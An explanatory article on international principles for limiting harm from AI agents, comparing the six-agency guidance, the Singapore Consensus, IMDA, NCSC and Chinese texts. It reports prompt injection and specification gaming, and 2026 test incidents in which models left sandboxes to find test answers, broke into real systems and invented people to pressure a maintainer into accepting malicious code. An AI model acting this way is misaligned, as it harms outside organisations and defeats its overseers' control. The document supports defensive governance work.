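# Risk-mitigation principles for AI agents and how countries draft them together

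## What AI agents are and why shared principles were written

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human involvement. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent works towards a goal, such as keeping a server running or settling a company's bills, over many steps that can include looking things up, changing files and sending messages. By 2026 companies were connecting agents to customer databases, code repositories and financial software, and governments and researchers had begun to publish principles for limiting the harm agents can do. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published one set of principles in May 2026, and an international expert exchange convened by Singapore produced another set of ten.

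Some AI systems are more agentic than others. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) places systems at the low end of the scale if they only help a person decide, or if they produce outputs without acting in the world. The same model can be at either end, depending on the software around it.

### The parts of an agent and one cycle of work

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (hereafter the six-agency guidance) describes an agent as a system built around a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can read and produce it. The model is connected to tools (other software it can use), outside data sources, a memory that carries notes from one step to the next, and a planning routine that splits a goal into smaller tasks. The agent also has privileges, meaning permissions to read, change or send things.

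A company that buys parts from two hundred suppliers might use an agent to handle their invoices. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record, and prepares payments for a clerk to release at the end of the day. To do this, it can search the order database, edit supplier records, send email and draft transfers at the bank.

Suppose a company's AI agent receives an emailed invoice for forty valves, totaling €8,400. The software around the model combines the company's instructions, a list of available tools, any stored notes on the supplier and the email into one text. The model reads that text and produces a tool call, which is a request to outside software, in this case to fetch the purchase order. The software checks that the agent has permission, carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on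 the longer text and produces a request for the delivery record. In the next round, it drafts the payment if the figures agree. The model has no direct access to the bank. It only produces text, which ordinary software turns into action, so a company can add a check before the action is carried out, and that check can work even when the model is wrong.

### Four sources of harm

The simplest risk is that the agent makes a mistake. It matches the valve invoice to last month's order, which the company has already paid, and concludes that the supplier is billing twice. It then flags the supplier's account and emails a complaint. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written on automated incident response, described a pattern in which an agent makes one wrong decision and then makes things worse with further actions based on it.

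In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a fraudster might write in an invoice's small print that the supplier has changed banks and that the accounts system should update its records before paying. A clerk might phone the supplier to check. An agent may simply make the change, because it receives the company's instructions and the fraudster's in the same stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which have authority.

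Computer scientists call the general problem the confused deputy, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to misuse it on their behalf. Tallam (2026) observes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that every agent that acts for other people is a potential confused deputy. The six-agency guidance includes a scenario similar to that of the invoice agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits that access, and starts altering contracts and approving payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every recorded action.

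An agent can also cause harm when nobody has attacked it and it has misread nothing. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. If the company scores its invoice agent by the share of invoices it matches, the agent can raise its score as much by editing a purchase order to agree with an invoice as by finding the right order.

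Finally, an agent can pass an error to other agents. Suppose a second agent ranks suppliers by how many billing disputes they have caused. It reads the false complaint about the valves, moves the supplier down the list, and orders from another supplier. Anyone who inspects only the second agent will find it working correctly.

### Why acting is harder to catch than answering

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still has to read it and act on it, and that pause is a built-in safety check. Most of an agent's steps have no such pause. A clerk who uses an agent to pay a supplier sees the finished payment, but by then the agent may have made a dozen tool calls, and some of them, such as emailing the supplier or changing the bank details, took effect immediately.

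Automatically checking each step is of limited help because, Tallam argues, the danger often lies in a sequence of actions that are each permitted on their own. The invoice agent is allowed to read confidential price agreements and to email suppliers. If it reads the agreements and then sends an email, it may leak one supplier's prices to a competitor. Conventional access control would approve both steps because it judges each request without considering earlier ones. The company could bring the pause back by making the clerk approve every tool call, but people asked to approve too much soon stop looking closely.

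### Several safeguards, several owners

Each of these checks sometimes fails, so security engineers put several in series, an approach they call defence in depth. Suppose an email filter, a permission check and the clerk each miss one fraudulent instruction in ten. If the three fail independently, one instruction in a thousand gets past all of them.

That calculation assumes that the three checks fail independently, which may not hold. If all three compare the payment with the same supplier record, and the fraudster manages to change that record in one attempt out of fifty, those attempts pass every check. The overall failure rate is then at least one in fifty, twenty times worse than first calculated, even though each check alone is as good as before. A fourth check that uses the same record would not help here, but a phone call to the supplier would help a good deal.

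Different organisations are also responsible for different safeguards. The model developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and can run classifiers, which are filters that detect misuse. The agent developer builds the software around the model and chooses what tools exist, what the software checks before each tool call and what it records. The deployer (here, the company with the invoices) sets the agent's access and spending limits and names the person who releases payments. A cloud platform often supplies the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. One firm can fill more than one of these roles. When the roles are split, each party has limited knowledge and control: the company cannot retrain the model, and the model developer does not know that this particular agent can edit bank details. A safeguard can then be missing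 because each side assumes the other has provided it, as happened at least once in 2026.

### From 1975 to 2023

Most of the thinking behind these principles is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for computers that hold many people's data. Nobody knew a method for building a large system without security flaws, so they wrote down what experience had taught. Designers of AI agents also rely largely on principles, for much the same reason.

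Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, a set of lecture notes, reprints the original wording, and four of the eight bear directly on agents:

- Least privilege: every program and user should have only the access the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.
- Fail-safe defaults: the system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A faulty rule that grants access tends to fail by refusing, and people notice quickly. A faulty rule that blocks access fails by letting someone in, and perhaps nobody notices.
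- Complete mediation: the system should check every access to every object, and designers should distrust shortcuts that save time by remembering an earlier answer.
- Separation of privilege: a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because no single accident or deception opens it. The clerk who releases the agent's payments holds the second key.

The warning about remembered answers still applies. In another scenario in the six-agency guidance, a customer-support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over one component and uses the outdated permissions to reach billing and refunds.

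In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". He found the same of attempts to codify security principles for general use, which is a discouraging precedent for the lists of 2026. Complete mediation is also the principle Tallam wants to extend furthest, from checking every access to checking every step of an agent's reasoning.

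In their 1975 principles, Saltzer and Schroeder also assumed a simpler set of actors. They define a "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. With agents, a person may instruct a planning agent, which instructs a second agent, which calls a tool. Existing authorisation systems typically record only the last caller in this chain.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to write principles specifically for AI agents. They defined agentic systems as those that pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision, and argued that the parties who build and run them need to agree on baseline responsibilities. They proposed seven practices. Two have clear precedents. Limiting which actions an agent can take at all resembles least privilege, and attributability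 (being able to trace an action to someone) continues the idea of the accountable principal. Four others respond to the new kind of machine: testing whether an agent suits a task, setting sensible default behaviours, keeping its reasoning readable and having software monitor it. The seventh is interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent partway, which none of the eight principles of 1975 covers.

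### The incidents of summer 2026

Until mid-2026, much of the case for such principles rested on scenarios and laboratory results. Then, within about three weeks, reports about four AI companies and a government institute described agents going beyond their assigned limits during tests.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also got into a few accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

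Two of the four sources of harm appear here. The agents pursued their goal in a way nobody intended, and impossible tasks seem to have pushed them to do so. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent had noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused; another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. People had a chance to step in about two weeks before the break-in, when a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

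OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the models extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real machines. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

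The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm running the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. However, Anthropic is judging its own product, and its account includes evidence against that judgement, because one older model recognised that its target was real and carried on. The newest of the three models also recognised this and stopped.

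Meta's case looks similar. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems during a test, and one source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said it changed some of them. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. TechTarget reported that it emerged a few days later that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had used an unintended internet connection to look up answers to its test.

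The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had opened the internet connection on purpose. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

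The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI tests all asked models to hack something and ran with some of the usual safeguards off, so they don't indicate how often an invoice agent would misbehave. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The human mistakes are more relevant to an ordinary company, which could also leave open a connection that everyone believes is closed, or dismiss an alert. In the tests, the agents' misbehaviour came from working hard at their assigned tasks. No outsider hijacked them, although prompt injection had been the familiar worry.

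On 20 August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies behind the May guidance, published new advice, citing as its reason several incidents in which AI models carried out unsanctioned or unintended activity. It does not appear to have named the incidents, but the timing leaves little doubt about which ones it meant. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* reports that a statement by the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called recent incidents "a serious reminder of the risks" but discussed no individual cases. According to Mascellino (2026), *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice is that organisations should first ask how much autonomy an agent needs, should not rely solely on the safeguards inside a model, and should be able to halt an agent immediately. The NCSC called the advice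 interim and said formal guidance would replace it.

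## What the lists say and where they differ

By late 2026, governments and researchers had published at least five texts that list measures for keeping AI agents safe. The texts overlap heavily but differ on how much freedom an agent should have, which kinds of harm count, and who should keep a register of agents. Nearly all are advisory. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties on logging and human oversight will not apply before December 2027.

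### Ten principles and the hazards they answer

The most systematic list is the companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). The report came out of an expert exchange that Singapore convened in May 2026. It pairs each of its ten principles with a hazard, and an agent that handles a company's invoices can illustrate all ten.

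1. Least privilege, against agents that gain or use more access than a task needs. The invoice agent gets access to a supplier's record while it handles that supplier's invoice, and loses it afterwards.
2. Traceable identity, against actions that nobody can pin on a particular agent or on the person who authorised it. The agent logs in to the bank under its own name, with proof that the clerk authorised it.
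3. Auditability, against actions that leave no usable record. A tamper-evident audit log holds every tool call, with its inputs and results.
4. Validated deployment, against releasing an agent whose ways of failing nobody has studied. The company tests the agent on old invoices and then starts with a handful of suppliers.
5. Adversarial resilience, against attackers who hijack the agent or tamper with the tools it depends on. Testers send it invoices with hidden instructions before a fraudster does.
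6. Multi-agent stability, against failures that arise between agents that each work correctly on their own. The agent that ranks suppliers does not treat the invoice agent's complaints as established fact.
7. Runtime assurance, against an agent that drifts away from the behaviour the company approved, perhaps because false notes have built up in its memory. Separate software compares its actions with a baseline.
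8. Interruptibility, against harmful actions that people cannot pause, stop or reverse. The company can halt a batch of payments midway, and the agent cannot disable the control.
9. Legibility, against decisions that people cannot follow. An audit log may record that the agent flagged a supplier. A legible account also shows that it had compared the invoice with last month's order.
10. Human oversight, against serious or irreversible steps that no person has properly reviewed. The clerk checks the payments before releasing them.

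The first three principles apply to design, the next three to testing and deployment, and the last four to operation. Bengio and colleagues find the strongest agreement on the design principles, where developers could adapt older security methods, and much less on multi-agent systems. They call their findings exploratory.

Each principle also comes with a division of tasks among the agent developer, the deployer and others. A written division like this might have helped Anthropic and Irregular, whose misunderstanding left an internet connection open during tests.

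### The government texts

The six-agency guidance starts from five categories of risk. Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. Design and configuration risks come from faulty set-up, such as permissions that the system checks only once. Behaviour risks arise when agents act in unexpected or exploitable ways. In the agencies' example, an organisation lets an agent install software updates on all its devices, and an insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, although the insider has no authority to ask. Structural risks come from the connections among agents and tools, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks come from long chains of agents and scattered logs, which make it hard to tell which component caused an error such as a wrong payment.

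More than a hundred recommendations follow, sorted by whether the reader is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent. Many are more specific than the Singapore principles. For example, an agent should not be able to write to the logs or change its own privileges, and a person should have to approve any request to delete an audit record. For high-stakes actions, the agencies want several agents to agree and a person to approve as well. The length is a drawback because the agencies rarely indicate which measures a small company should take first.

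Singapore's government has its own text, separate from the experts' companion report. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to limit an agent's risks in advance, name the people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life and prepare the employees who will use it. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies.

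IMDA's framework distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what it can access, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself what to do. An invoice agent that can access the bank but must follow a fixed procedure has a wide action-space and little autonomy. An agent that can investigate billing errors however it likes, but only by reading files, has a narrow action-space and a lot of autonomy. A company can reduce its risk by limiting either one. The framework also lists four occasions for human approval: when the stakes are high, when the action is irreversible, when the agent is behaving unusually, and when the user has set a personal limit, such as a maximum purchase price.

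The NCSC's August advice concentrates on the environment in which an agent runs. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) reports that the NCSC recommends always running agents in a sandbox and grades network access on four levels. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the levels. At level 1, the agent has unrestricted internet access. At level 2 it can reach only approved addresses, and at level 3 only the service that runs the model. At level 4 it has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the sandbox. An invoice agent that emails suppliers and drafts transfers at a bank could not work at level 3 or 4, because it needs to reach outside services other than the model.

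The NCSC also makes some practical points. During a long task, the software may lose an instruction when it compresses the agent's earlier text to save space, so critical instructions may need repeating. Turner reports that organisations may want to run their first experiments during office hours, when more people are around to watch. Halting an agent may require cutting its network access and its link to the model as well as stopping its program.

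Several Chinese bodies have published texts that bear on agents. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety and Governance Framework, from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, covers AI in general. Bengio and colleagues report that it includes operational logs, circuit breakers and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations, and that it assigns systems to safety classes by setting, intelligence and scale. TC260 has also published a research report on agent safety and is drafting a specification. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued Implementation Opinions specifically on agents, which call for a central registration platform. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has recommended that deployers enforce least privilege and give agents no administrator rights. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology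 (CAICT), a research institute, has started a project to test open-source agents with simulated attacks.

The table below compares the government texts with the ten Singapore principles. The NCSC column relies on Turner, and the Chinese column on Bengio and colleagues. A dash means that Turner doesn't mention the measure, though the original NCSC advice may include it.

| Principle | Six-agency guidance | IMDA | NCSC, August 2026 | China |
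|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Minimum access, short-lived credentials | Minimum tools and data | Only the permissions the task needs | Minimum access, no administrator rights (industry ministry) |
| Traceable identity | Cryptographic identity for each agent | Unique identity tied to a person, department or supervising agent | Unique identity for each agent | Central registration platform (Opinions) |
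| Auditability | Logs of actions, tool use and exchanges between agents | Logs of actions and decisions | Protected logs, unalterable where possible | Operational logs (TC260) |
| Validated deployment | Testing, then wider access in phases | Testing, then gradual rollout | First experiments in office hours | Safety classes by setting, intelligence and scale (TC260) |
| Adversarial resilience | Threat modelling and simulated attacks | Threat modelling and simulated attacks | Threat modelling, regular checks of the sandbox | Simulated attacks on open-source agents (CAICT) |
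| Multi-agent stability | Separate roles, tests of several agents together | Warnings about conflict, collusion and uncontrolled growth in numbers | — | Warnings about spreading errors, deadlock and overload (TC260 research report) |
| Runtime assurance | Monitoring for drift from approved goals | Continuous monitoring and testing | Near-real-time monitoring | Security of an agent's memory and actions (TC260 draft specification) |
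| Interruptibility | Interruption during tasks, rollback | Procedures for taking agents offline | Immediate halt, including network access | Circuit breakers and one-click control (TC260) |
| Legibility | Interpretability tools, readable records of tool use | Short, clear approval requests | — | Explainable reasoning and outputs (TC260) |
| Human oversight | Approval for high-impact actions | Approval on four kinds of occasion | Oversight of higher-risk uses, with named people responsible | Warning that human reviewers can be overwhelmed (TC260 research report) |

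The lists overlap heavily, but this is weaker evidence than if separate teams had reached the same answer independently. Bengio and colleagues took some of their hazards from the six-agency guidance and TC260's research report, and IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing of the Singapore Consensus. Much of the remaining overlap comes from the same older security practice.

The lists also use similar labels for measures of different strength. The six agencies want people to be able to interrupt an agent during a task. The NCSC wants an organisation to be able to cut the agent off immediately. Bengio and colleagues add that the agent must not be able to tamper with the control.

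### Minor tasks only, or autonomy by stages

The six-agency guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues would let people relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

Under the agencies' rule, a company would struggle to justify the invoice agent, since it reads confidential price agreements and drafts payments. The company could perhaps keep an agent that only matches invoices to orders and flags discrepancies. Under the Singapore principles, it could start with those tasks, then let the agent draft payments for the clerk, and after a long enough good record let it release small payments on its own. IMDA would be more cautious about that last step, because it lists payments among the irreversible actions that a person should approve.

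The agencies' guidance is not entirely consistent. It limits agents to low-risk tasks, but it also recommends "graduated autonomy", with more access at each phase, and explains how to approve high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks should never propose. The limit makes more sense if it is temporary. The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and putting containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. But they do not define low risk or say what evidence would justify lifting the limit.

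The NCSC, one of the six agencies, issued less strict interim advice in August. Turner reports that the advice is mainly for organisations whose agents will have significant autonomy, and that it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. It includes a category, "human out of the loop", for agents that work without human review. The NCSC has not formally reversed its position. It may have concluded that companies were deploying such agents anyway and needed help containing them.

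A case study from IMDA shows how the definition of low risk affects what an agent is allowed to do alone. Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, scored its internal IT requests by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent now resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, though Dayos plans to reconsider some of these as safeguards improve. The fully automated requests include password resets, which Dayos rates as low in severity and fully reversible. A security agency might well disagree, because a fraudulent password reset is a common way to take over an account.

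### Security and wider harm

The six agencies wrote for people who defend computer systems. They regard AI agents as IT systems and recommend managing them within existing cybersecurity frameworks. This is practical because most large organisations already have a security team and procedures for handling incidents.

IMDA covers more kinds of harm than the six-agency guidance. It lists biased choice of suppliers as a harm in its own right, alongside data breaches. A purchasing agent could cause this harm by regularly passing over small suppliers that would have done the job just as well, even if nobody has broken in and the agent has stayed within its permissions. In the six-agency guidance, bias appears mainly as one of many patterns that monitoring should look for.

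IMDA also notes that employees who hand over a task to an agent may lose the skills they need to check the result or to carry on when the agent fails, so its framework recommends training to maintain those skills. Another of its concerns is that pricing agents at different companies could monitor one another's prices and converge on higher ones without being told to collude, which no permission check inside a single company would catch.

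Bengio and colleagues use a different scope, leaving out risks that agents share with other AI systems unless the ability to act makes those risks worse. They also have less confidence in existing methods than the six agencies do, and argue that agents require a shift from aligning a model in advance to governing the whole system while it runs.

### Registers of agents

The six agencies and IMDA recommend that an organisation keep a central list of its own agents. The agencies also recommend denying access to any agent not on the list. The Chinese Opinions call for a platform with a broader scope. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, a query would return an agent's developer, deployment method, protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certification. A Chinese standards committee has begun drafting national standards for agent identity codes and registration.

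The difference matters when an agent deals with people outside the organisation that runs it. A supplier that receives an odd email from an invoice agent has no access to the sender's internal list. With a central register, the supplier could in principle find out who built the agent and what it can do. The NCSC suggests a lighter method, where organisations add identifying information to their agents' outgoing communications. This requires no central authority, but the recipient has to trust the information unless there is some way to verify it.

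A central register would also let its operator see which companies use agents and how. The register may be hard to keep up to date, because software increasingly creates agents for a single task and deletes them soon afterwards.

### Advice and law

The six agencies state that their guidance is not legal advice and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

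The Chinese texts are harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues describe parts of TC260's framework as mandates, but TC260 is a standards committee and its framework is not a statute. The Opinions are a policy document that calls for a registration platform, which may not be running yet. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even least privilege, one of the most widely shared principles, is not yet an enforceable regulation.

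The EU's AI Act is law, and two of its articles overlap with the lists. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its operation. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. They must also be able to decide not to use it, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

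Articles 12 and 14 both require less than the Singapore principles. Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence, although Bengio and colleagues cite it as part of an emerging baseline of automatic, tamper-evident records. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but not explicitly one that the system cannot interfere with.

Whether the articles apply depends on what a system is for, not on whether it is an agent. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, can also be high-risk. An invoice agent normally wouldn't be high-risk, but the same software probably would be if the company adapted it to shortlist job applicants.

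The high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Other EU law, such as data protection, already applies to agents.

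### The leaders' declarations

Political leaders have asked for control over AI in much broader terms. One example is the September 2026 declaration "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (frontier models are the most capable ones). The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, cites that declaration as groundwork but puts more weight on testing and openness. Its signatories call for a predictable regulatory framework, rigorous evaluation standards and immediate results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. They also commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

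Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign it. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

Both declarations are about models, while most measures in the lists concern the permissions, software and people around a model. The declarations contain no engineering detail, so a company could not learn from them where to put a stop control or which payments a clerk should approve. One weakness the six agencies identify is that methods for evaluating agents are immature. The Paris Call could still help with this, but only if the common framework tests agents with their tools and permissions, as well as the models inside them.

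### Gaps in the lists

Bengio and colleagues designed their controls for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The largest omission they acknowledge in their principles is agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what people intended.

Suppose training has given the invoice agent the goal of a high match rate, and the agent edits purchase orders to raise the rate. It has permission to edit them, it acts under its own identity, and the log records every edit accurately. Least privilege limits the damage, and the log might let a careful reader notice the pattern, but neither control corrects the agent's goal.

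The boundary is blurred. The companion report's own principle of runtime assurance covers shifts in an agent's goals during operation, and the main Singapore report sets research priorities on loss of control. The six-agency guidance goes further into the problem, surprisingly for a cybersecurity document. It covers agents that find loopholes in their instructions, behave differently under evaluation or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's stated intentions with its behaviour, and its active goals with an approved baseline. These checks could expose some misaligned agents but would be less useful against an agent that can tell when someone is checking.

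Bengio and colleagues list several other gaps. An organisation could satisfy all ten principles and its agents could still harm uninvolved people through effects that spread across society. Current practice treats tools as fixed, although a change to a tool's description or a remote service can alter what an agent does. Agents that improve themselves may no longer resemble the version that passed the tests. Insurers have no mature way to price an agent's failures, and methods for assigning responsibility are also at an early stage.

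The companion report does not cover retiring agents either. When an agent is retired, someone has to revoke its credentials, shut down its background tasks and any agents it has created, and preserve the audit evidence. If a company replaces its invoice agent and skips these steps, the old one may still have access to the bank.

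## How bodies from several countries agree on one text

The lists overlap partly because of how they were written. In 2026, groups spanning several countries produced agreed texts on AI in three ways. Six cybersecurity agencies wrote one together and published it under all their names. An expert exchange in Singapore distilled existing rules, research and company practice into another. National AI institutes were the slowest, running joint tests before they agreed on written guidance. That guidance covers how to evaluate AI models, so the main cross-country lists of measures for agents come from the cybersecurity agencies and the Singapore exchange.

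### Agencies writing together

The Australian Signals Directorate led the six-agency guidance. It published the text on its own website, and the Australian government holds the copyright. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* says the Canadian agency "joined" the Australians in releasing the text. The other agencies are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK. All five countries belong to the Five Eyes, a long-standing intelligence alliance, so the agencies were used to working together.

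The agencies drew heavily on their own earlier advice for the guidance. Its reading list includes two earlier publications on AI systems in general: the UK centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from 2023, and the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024. Each is listed under a different agency, which suggests that the agencies take turns to lead. New Zealand is the only one of the five countries with no publication on the list. The agencies also drew on outside work, such as a list of the ten main risks of agents from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security specialists.

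The document doesn't describe earlier drafts, outside comments or disagreements among the authors, so it is hard to explain why the agencies restrict agents to low-risk tasks and then describe how to approve high-stakes ones. One agency may have insisted on the restriction and another on the instructions, or different people may have written the two passages and nobody reconciled them.

Co-authorship commits an agency to fairly little. The agencies did not promise to enforce the guidance, update it or keep their later advice consistent with it. Each does lend its reputation to every recommendation, because the recommendations appear in the name of all the "authoring agencies". NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* also presents the text on the New Zealand centre's own website and names all six agencies as co-authors.

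At least two of the agencies have since moved away from the strictest reading of the joint guidance. The UK centre's interim advice in August let each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The Australian agency published advice on using agents for cyber defence, which is sensitive and not low-risk. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the agency recommends giving agents more autonomy as confidence in them grows, and refers readers to the joint guidance for details. The agencies seem to treat the joint text as a common base for their own advice.

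This route suits specific recommendations. Six agencies with the same job can agree on details such as who must approve deleting a log. They also share blind spots, and no company, consumer group or country outside the alliance is among the authors.

### Experts distilling what exists

Singapore's government started the second process by convening the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. IMDA staff ran the secretariat with two non-governmental organisations, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. Bengio and colleagues list a steering committee of 14, mostly academics, with one member from a government agency, Lee Wan Sie of IMDA.

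The companion report on agents collects hazards from a Chinese standards committee's research report, the six-agency guidance, OWASP's list and academic papers. It then pairs each hazard with one of the ten principles.

For each principle, Bengio and colleagues next looked for matching government texts and company practices. For traceable identity, they cite IMDA's framework, a US cybersecurity centre's work on agent identity, China's plan for a register, the EU AI Act, and identity products from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. They treat it as a "signal of convergence" when several sources appear to have adopted a principle independently.

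The draft then went through several rounds of written comments and in-person discussion. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the report came out in July. Reviewers included attendees, a planning committee and other experts. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a broad consensus among researchers but do not record who objected to what.

The report's contributors include government staff from the AI safety or security institutes of the UK, South Korea and Japan, the EU AI Office, India's Ministry of Electronics and IT, and Singapore's digital ministry and IMDA. Two contributors came from CAICT, the Chinese research institute. No US government body appears among the affiliations, but the report uses US government documents, and its contributors include staff from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft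 and Meta.

The people on the list took part, but their employers did not necessarily endorse the text. Bengio and colleagues call the main report a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", and do not present the ten principles as the position of any contributor's institution. UK AISI had one employee on the list, which does not mean that the British government adopted the principles. The six-agency guidance carries more official weight because the agencies themselves are its authors.

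Expert drafting has the compensating advantage that people from rival countries can take part. Chinese and American organisations both contributed to the Singapore text, whereas China has no part in the six-agency guidance or the network of national institutes. Officials who could not sign a joint text with a rival government can still comment on an experts' draft.

### A network of institutes

The third route began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments declared that they intended to cooperate on AI safety science. That November, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. All ten are still members.

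The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, common practices for testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members hoped to support "interoperable principles and best practices", meaning rules that can differ between countries but still work together. They made few firm promises, agreeing to work together "in line with our mandates" and to share results "as appropriate".

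Their first agreed text on method had similar escape clauses. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed in the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, repeated over time and reproducible. Each member could still adapt any assessment, and any trade-off between risks and benefits, to its own national framework. Ten governments can agree quickly on terms like these because none of them has to change anything. They found it harder to run the same test.

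### The joint test of agents

The network's members ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, then a third specifically on agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates the third test's publication to July 2025. All ten members except the United States took part in that test.

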